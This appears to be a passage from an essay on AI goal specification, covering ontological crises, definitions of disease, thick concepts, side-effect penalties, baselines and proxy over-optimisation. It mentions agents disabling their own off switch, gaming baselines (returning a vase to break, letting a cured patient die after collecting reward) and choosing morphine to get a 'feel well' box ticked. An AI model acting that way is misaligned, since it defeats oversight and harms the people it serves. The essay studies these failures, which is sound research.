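In 2011, Peter de Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal across such a change, which he called an ontological crisis. The method that de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes does not rewrite the goal. It translates each state of the new model back into the old one and scores it there. If φ gives the probability that a new state s corresponds to an old state o, the new score is:

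U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that lets each model imitate the other as well as possible. Let T₀ and T₁ describe how an action changes the state in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ describe what the machine's sensors show in each state. He wants:

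T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The first condition is that translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back should give nearly the same result as using the new model directly. The second is that the two models should agree about what the sensors show. De Blanc requires the same in the opposite direction, and quantifies the total disagreement with a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

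De Blanc's example is a machine that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map that de Blanc's program found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

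| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old one | Score for "right end" | Score for "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end carries over perfectly, because the sensors identify it in both models. Under "third square", the fourth square now scores highest and the middle one gets half credit. That is a sensible reading, but a designer who had counted from the left would have wanted the new third square, and we can't tell from the corridor's structure which one the designer meant.

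De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires both models to have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and the search becomes impractical for large models. Even for the corridor, the program produced several maps, and he reports the best from ten runs. The map also depends only on how states behave and appear, so it can't preserve a goal that distinguishes two states with identical behaviour and appearance.

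### What later work adds

*Ontology identification* calls the problem "utility rebinding" and gives no formula for solving it, but clarifies what a solution would have to do. For example, a machine that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bond but is heavier. Arbital's definition accepts any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have written that. The machine's old goal may contain nothing that settles such edge cases. An obvious remedy is for the machine to ask the programmers, but that works only if it can still identify "programmers" in its new model.

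The entry also argues that the problem will appear well before any new physics is discovered. A realistic machine would use several levels of description at once, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. One suggestion is to write a program that recognises diamond by its structure, for instance as units that each bond to four similar units in a tetrahedron, and to run it again whenever the representation changes.

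The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* suggests looking for whatever explains a pattern in the observations. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Suppose scientists have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider that passes the first reaches the second 100 steps later, so the scientists could come to believe in gliders before learning anything about cells. Once they have a full model of the cells, they can search it for why the two sensors' readings are related. In principle, a machine with a complete model of quantum fields could find "strawberry" in the same way.

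This is close to the idea of a natural latent, which also accounts for what separate observations have in common, and it gives some reason to expect concepts such as temperature to survive a change of theory. A less hopeful view, which *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* attributes to Yudkowsky, is that powerful AIs will have alien concepts, which will become more alien as the AIs improve. On that view, only an objective "natural enough" to survive translation into those concepts would be safe to give them. Diamond is a better candidate than most, but nobody has yet shown how to give an AI even that objective.

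A designer with a modest task can mostly avoid the problem by using a system whose model doesn't change. MatterGen describes every crystal by its elements, their positions and the unit cell, and will never switch to a description in terms of quarks. But its description was already too simple for TaCr₂O₆, because it assigns a definite element to each site, while in the real sample tantalum and chromium share sites at random. Zeni and colleagues handled this much as de Blanc would have, by treating the real material as several ordered crystals that MatterGen could have described. The calculated stiffness was 222 GPa for the crystal MatterGen had generated and 219 GPa for two others, so for this goal it hardly mattered which one was matched to the sample.

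## Where terms that depend on human interests cannot be avoided

Curing malaria matters far more to most people than finding a stiffer crystal, and at first it also seems possible to state the task in physical terms. Malaria is caused by *Plasmodium*, single-celled parasites that mosquitoes carry from person to person. They multiply in the liver and then in the red blood cells. A biologist can identify the parasite by its genome and count it under a microscope, so a designer might ask for a patient with no parasites in the blood.

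A dead patient soon satisfies that request. Some living patients satisfy it before the infection is gone, because the species *Plasmodium vivax* can lie dormant in the liver for months before returning to the blood. The designer can ask instead for no living *Plasmodium* cells anywhere in the body. To exclude corpses, the designer can add that the body must keep regulating itself, keeping its temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within stated ranges without help from machines. A capable modeller of animal life would probably already have the concept of self-regulation, and the ranges are merely human-referring.

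This version is much better, but it still allows outcomes that no doctor would call a cure. Severe malaria can injure the brain, and a patient who never regains consciousness may still breathe and keep a steady temperature. Quinine, an old malaria drug, can damage hearing. The designer could keep adding conditions, or could write "the patient is well" and hope that this covers them all. The World Health Organization's constitution, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". A system that applied this definition literally would also have to check for problems other than malaria, such as loneliness.

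### Is disease a biological category?

The philosopher Christopher Boorse has a definition that would let the designer stop well short of loneliness. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, defends the view that disease is a purely biological matter. On this view, the function of a body part is what it contributes to survival and reproduction. A condition is pathological if some part's ability to perform its function is well below what is statistically normal for the species, sex and age. In symbols, part i is diseased if:

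Fᵢ < cᵢ

Here Fᵢ measures how well the part works, and cᵢ is a value near the bottom of the range for people of the same sex and age. Someone has to choose how near the bottom, but this choice sets a tolerance, like the ones for crystals. A physiologist could then apply the definition without knowing what anyone wants.

Jerome Wakefield agrees that disease requires a biological dysfunction and that dysfunction is a matter of fact. But his paper *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014) argues that a dysfunction is a medical disorder only if it also harms the person, and that whether it does is a value judgement. One of his examples is Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, who carried typhoid bacteria for decades without symptoms. Wakefield thinks she had a clear dysfunction but no disorder.

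The case matters for malaria because many adults in places where the disease is common carry the parasite without feeling ill. Boorse isn't sure that Mallon's bacteria amounted to a dysfunction, since bacteria growing on a gallstone may damage no cells. But he accepts that pathogens which destroy ordinary body cells by multiplying inside them do cause a dysfunction, unless some benefit makes up for it. Malaria parasites destroy red blood cells in this way. So on Boorse's account the symptomless carrier has a disease, while on Wakefield's the answer depends on whether the infection harms the carrier.

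Boorse is probably right about how doctors use the word "disease". Pathologists find some emphysema, a destruction of the lung's air spaces, in as many as half of all people, but a national survey found that only 18 in 1,000 had ever been told by a health worker that they had it. In type 1 diabetes, about 85% of the insulin-producing cells are gone by the time symptoms appear, and it would be odd to say that the disease began only then.

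Wakefield's account explains other cases better. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and he thinks a harm requirement can make sense of that decision whether or not a dysfunction is involved. Boorse answers that if the harm account fits psychiatry but not the rest of medicine, psychiatry's place in medicine is in doubt. The example matters for task specification mainly because it shows that, under a harm requirement, a condition can stop being a disorder when social values change, without any change in anyone's body.

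A designer who sides with Boorse gets a definition of pathology that doesn't depend on human interests, but not a usable goal. Boorse counts even a single dead cell in most tissues as trivial pathology, and he accepts that to a pathologist nobody is normal. A system told to remove all pathology would therefore never finish, and it would have no reason to treat brain disease before toenail disease. Ranking dysfunctions by their effect on survival and reproduction would make infertility grave even for a patient who wants no children, and deafness minor if it shortened nobody's life. Boorse expects people to add whatever values they like to his concepts to build further ones, such as "harmful disease" and "disease that insurance should cover".

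A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene has some protection against malaria. Boorse thinks his theory and ordinary medicine both seem to classify this condition as pathological, though he allows that the concept of disease may be too vague to give a clear answer in this case. A system that removed all pathology might also remove the protection.

Some medical categories are defined by a measurement, but the cutoff depends on a judgement about treatment. In *Boundaries of Disease*, Boorse concludes that high blood pressure and high cholesterol, as doctors now define them, are not true diseases but at best "categories of justified medical treatment". In 2017 American heart specialists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 millimetres of mercury, and the share of American adults classed as having it rose from about 32% to 46%. As with the supply-risk limit, a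 machine can apply either number, but choosing between them requires deciding how much inconvenience and risk the benefits of treatment justify.

On a more radical view, the line between normal and abnormal bodies reflects social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ron Amundson's claim that this division "has no firmer footing than the partitioning into races". That may be right about some disabilities, where the disadvantage comes largely from buildings and attitudes, but it is hard to believe about malaria, in which a parasite bursts blood cells. The biology of malaria can go into a specification as it stands, but the judgement of which losses matter most to a patient can't.

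### Could a long physical description replace "harm"?

The philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to think that a designer could not replace "harm" with a list of physical conditions, however long. His argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the disentangling argument, concerns what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "courageous", which both describe an act and evaluate it.

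Giving a child a painful injection is cruel if the nurse has a painless version in the next room and can't be bothered to fetch it, but not if the injection treats malaria and nothing gentler is available. The needle, the nerves and the child's cries may be the same in both cases. McDowell argued that someone who didn't share the outlook behind a word like "cruel" might find no pattern in the acts it covers, and so couldn't tell how to apply it to new ones. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) states the resulting claim, known as shapelessness, that the acts a moral concept correctly applies to have no natural property in common.

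Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that philosophers who think thick concepts can't be split into a description and an evaluation have to accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of holism. Holism means that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, the fact that an act would keep a promise is usually a reason to do it, but not if the promise was to do something terrible.

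Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that nobody could have learned the words if there were no pattern. People meet a limited number of examples, then apply "cruel" to new cases and mostly agree with one another. The best explanation is that they have picked up on something the examples share, even if it is very complicated.

The shared feature can be a disjunction, a property of the form "this or that". Suppose there are only four games:

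| Game | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Yes | No | No |
| G₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
| G₃ | No | Yes | Yes |
| G₄ | No | No | Yes |

No single feature appears in all four games, but each game has at least one of F₁, F₂ and F₃. Tsu notes that having one of these features must not reduce to the trivial property of being G₁, G₂, G₃ or G₄, since any four things share a property of that kind. A learner can use the three features to recognise a fifth game, but can't do so from a memorised list of the four.

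Tsu doesn't think the reply succeeds. One objection, which he takes from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern people can learn ought to be short and clear, yet nobody has written one down even for "game". Another is that people may judge new cases by their similarity to a few typical ones, as in the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, and so may not need a common property.

Neither objection rules out a pattern. People can learn to recognise faces without being able to say how, so a pattern can be learnable even if nobody can write it down. And "close enough to a typical case" is itself a pattern, once we know how to measure closeness. But that measure comes from the people who judge closeness, so describing the pattern may require describing them.

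Colour is a simpler example. Two lights with very different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a person, because the human eye has only three kinds of colour-sensing cell and each kind can respond equally to both mixtures. A physicist who knew nothing about eyes would see no reason to group the lights together, but a designer can define the group exactly with three curves that record how strongly each kind of cell responds to each wavelength.

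"Cruel" and "well" may be like this, with an entire upbringing and nervous system in place of the three curves. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that a pattern exists, but the shortest way to state it might be "what people like us would call cruel if they knew the facts", and applying that description requires a model of humans. Their reply doesn't help a domain-restricted system, because it shows that finite creatures with human responses can learn the pattern, and the system lacks those responses.

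The designer could instead have the system rely on the patient's own answer. The system could easily read a box marked "I feel well" without understanding what wellness is. But it would have a reason to choose whatever gets the box ticked, and a large dose of morphine might do that more reliably than a cure.

### Testing "no side effects"

Harm is hard to describe, so perhaps the system should avoid all side effects, since that seems to require no list of what people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) supports this idea by observing that side effects tend to be bad, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences.

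The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the deviation by the options that an agent closes off:

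d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum covers every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The measure is then the share of possible states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and can no longer reach.

A shelf holds a vase and a jam jar, each of which is either whole or broken. A robot that can break things but not mend them can reach all four possible states at the start. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both objects, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one object would receive no further penalty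 for breaking the other.

Relative reachability doesn't refer to anything people want, and in this example it gives the jar and the vase equal weight. But that equality depends on which details we choose to include when we describe the shelf. Suppose the description also records which of four ways the jar's label faces, as long as the jar is whole. The jar then has five possible conditions and the vase has two, which makes ten states. Breaking the vase makes five of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, while breaking the jar makes eight unreachable, for a penalty of 0.8.

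This is the ugly duckling problem again, applied to states instead of groupings. If every state counts equally, the result depends on how finely the description divides things. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent might learn from human feedback.

### Goals chosen at random

A related method looks less dependent on such choices. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could go on to collect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes:

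R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could collect 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Walking through a vase would reduce the 6 to 0, so the penalty before scaling is 6/20, or 0.3. Walking around the vase takes a little longer and reduces the 10 to 9, for a penalty of 1/20, or 0.05. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.2 for breaking the vase and about 0.03 for the detour.

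Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues generated 30 goals, each by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1, and tested the agent in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learner pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The full version of the new method avoided these side effects and passed all five tests. In one experiment, five random goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal prevented many side effects in larger environments.

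This is the best evidence that "no side effects" could be a convergent term. A broken machine or a blocked corridor obstructs many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often also protect what people want. Franklin-Hall makes a similar argument about categories that serve many different inquirers.

But the method protects the agent's abilities, which needn't match the patient's. If a robot gives a malaria patient a drug that leaves him deaf, the robot can still carry boxes and open doors, so the penalty may be close to zero unless one of its auxiliary goals involves the patient's hearing. Turner and colleagues expect that in more realistic settings, a few goals with some relevance to the task would work better than random ones, but someone would have to decide which goals are relevant.

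### What to compare with, and how much to care

The choice of baseline matters more than it seems to. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. consider the same three candidates, and each has a known failure.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
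| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The result of doing nothing for the next step only | A car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so spilling coffee in it costs nothing |

If a system cures a malaria patient who would have died without treatment, her survival is a continuing deviation from the inaction baseline. Once the system has collected its reward, it could remove that deviation by letting her die of something else. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to prevent later harm from the system's earlier actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that leaves the house to go shopping.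 If it doesn't shut the front door, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent should undo the opening of the door but not the shopping, and to tell the two apart it needs to know what the task was for.

Counting changes without judging how good or bad they are can also lead to worse outcomes. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller has to maximise production while minimising the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a lot of oxygen and another produces a little poison, so the controller chooses the one that produces poison. Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weak one still favours the poisonous reaction.

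The penalty's strength, λ, is hard to set in any case. In the grid worlds, finishing the task ended the agent's chance of achieving any auxiliary goal, so the total reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that someone who lowers the penalty in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

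One option is to penalise only irreversible changes. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a measure of irreversibility that a system can learn by watching which changes tend not to reverse themselves. This is close to what Kuroyanagi and Yuge's network learned from pictures of a gas, so different learners might well agree on it. They would also agree that cooking an omelette and wiping out a species are both irreversible. Driving *Plasmodium*, the malaria parasite, to extinction would rule out every future that contains it, and the physical measure of that loss could be as large as for the extinction of a songbird.

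### The baseline already contains human preferences

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, help to explain why penalties on change work as well as they do. They define the baseline value V∅ as how good the future is, by the designer's standards, if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is how good it would be if the state of the world had nothing to do with the designer's preferences. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

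V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

One worked example is a simple grid world in which a person has been moving towards a favourite square before the agent arrives. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from what the person would go on to do. An agent that reduced the total to 3.9 would have undone half the benefit, so its performance would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

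The instruction "leave the world as it is" carries a great deal of information about human preferences without referring to any of them, because the world already suits people in many ways. People have built things to suit themselves and continue to do so. Even the oxygen in the air suits them, because they evolved to breathe it.

Their other example, the computer game Minecraft, suggests how hard it would be to supply this information from scratch. A player has spent a long time building a city in a grid of a billion cells, each filled with one of 440 kinds of block. A program of only 12 symbols, plus some standard opening code, can describe a completely random grid. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could describe a state the player would find acceptable, because it would have to include information about parks and buildings. The same reasoning makes it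 unlikely that a short phrase in convergent terms could describe a good state of the real world.

A rule to preserve the present state of the world works only to the extent that this state is already good. The rule suits a robot carrying a box across a tidy room. With malaria, the present state is the problem, and the designer wants a large, permanent change to one part of the world and as little change as possible to the rest.

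*Low impact agency* (2023) reasonably argues that a system needs only a rough idea of what people value to keep its impact low. A system that knew everything people value wouldn't need a separate penalty for side effects. One that only has to keep its impact low needs to know roughly where the low-impact region is, and little about which disasters outside it are worse than others. But what counts as a big impact still depends on people. The moon's disappearance would count as one mainly because of its consequences for things they care about.

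In recent experiments with language-model agents, researchers have mostly stopped trying to define side effects neutrally. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one team at the expense of another that isn't present. In cases set up to tempt the agents, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. SafeLife, an earlier test, measured whether agents destroy blocks in their path. An agent could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, and which result matters more depends on values.

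### Translating wants into numbers first

People usually avoid these difficulties by making the value judgments themselves and handing over a proxy, as with the transit formula and the supply-risk score. Malaria researchers, for example, commonly count how many patients are free of parasites 28 days after treatment.

This works well when the system doesn't search very hard. An invented drug shows why it can fail when the search is more thorough. Suppose each extra unit of dose halves the number of surviving parasites, and harm to the liver grows with the square of the dose. The designer's proxy is the percentage of parasites killed. What the designer really wants is that percentage minus the harm:

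proxy = 100 (1 − 2⁻ˣ)

aim = 100 (1 − 2⁻ˣ) − x²

| Dose x | Proxy: parasites killed (%) | Harm to the liver | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 4 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 9 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 16 | 77.8 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 36 | 62.4 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 100 | −0.1 |

Up to a dose of 3, the proxy and the aim rise together, so a researcher who tested only those doses would think the proxy was excellent. From 3 to 10, the proxy rises by just over 12 points while the harm grows by 91. The easy gains are gone after a dose of 3, so the system can raise its score only by giving up more and more of something the score doesn't measure. At a dose of 10, the proxy score is nearly perfect, but the patient is slightly worse off than with no treatment.

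*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses objectives that leave out features people care about, and compares them to incomplete contracts in economics. A contract can't specify what should happen in every situation, so the parties rely on law, custom and good sense to fill the gaps. A system with knowledge of only chemistry can't fill the gaps in its objective this way.

The designer can limit the damage by setting a target instead of asking for as much as possible. A target of 90% stops the dose at about 3.3, which is very close to the best dose. A target of 99% would double the dose and bring the aim down to about 55. So a target helps only if the designer already knows roughly where the proxy stops being reliable.

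Another remedy is to measure the liver damage and include it. The system then sacrifices whatever is still left out, such as the patient's hearing. The table also relies on an unstated judgement that one point of liver damage cancels one percentage point of parasites, and no measurement of livers or parasites can establish that equivalence.

Proxies are most trustworthy when people have used them for a long time, understand how they fail and keep checking the results. Doctors, for example, rely on seeing the patient as well as on a 28-day blood test. A very capable system makes this checking harder, because it can find treatments unlike any that people have used the proxy to judge.

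### A neutral vocabulary can still carry a human choice

A specification with no evaluative words can still contain information about the people who wrote it. For example, a list of atomic coordinates can replace the name of a human protein, but someone still chose that protein from all possible molecules.

Information theory limits how much the choice of a task can reveal about the people who chose it. If a designer picks one protein from a database of 250 million sequences, the choice conveys at most log₂(250,000,000) ≈ 28 bits. That is far less information than a model of human psychology contains, and a system that knows only chemistry could do little with it. A thousand such tasks would reveal more. If most of the targets come from one species and nearly every task specifies 310 K and the acidity of blood, the system could infer that its users care about the inside of one kind of warm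 animal.

Suppose the malaria task reads "Find a molecule that kills cells with genome A and has no effect on cells with genome B." Every term is biological. If A is the parasite's genome and B is the patient's, the task is to find a medicine. If someone swaps the two letters, the task is to find a poison that kills people and spares the parasite. There is no biological reason to prefer either version, so the human interest enters through the order of the letters. That order is a single bit, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a flipped sign applies to it directly.

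*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. This is also true of abstract puzzles, particularly those designed to stand in for problems that people have.

Training data can reveal choices in the same way. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) points out that an archive of drug candidates contains only those that passed earlier selection, so it can't show how common each kind of molecule was among the original proposals. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals belonged to a family that chemists distrust, and they threw out nine-tenths of that family but only half of the rest. The archive would then hold 2 molecules from the family and 40 others, so the family's share would fall from 20% to under 5%. The archive has no "toxic" label, but a model trained on it would rarely suggest molecules from that family, and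 would have learned a human aversion as though it were a fact about chemistry.

A designer could hide the choice of targets by mixing the real targets with decoys. With 99 random proteins for every real target, the system would learn much less about what its users want, but it would spend 99% of its effort on molecules that nobody needs. Decoys also wouldn't hide the choices that shaped the archive, which people made years before anyone wrote the task.
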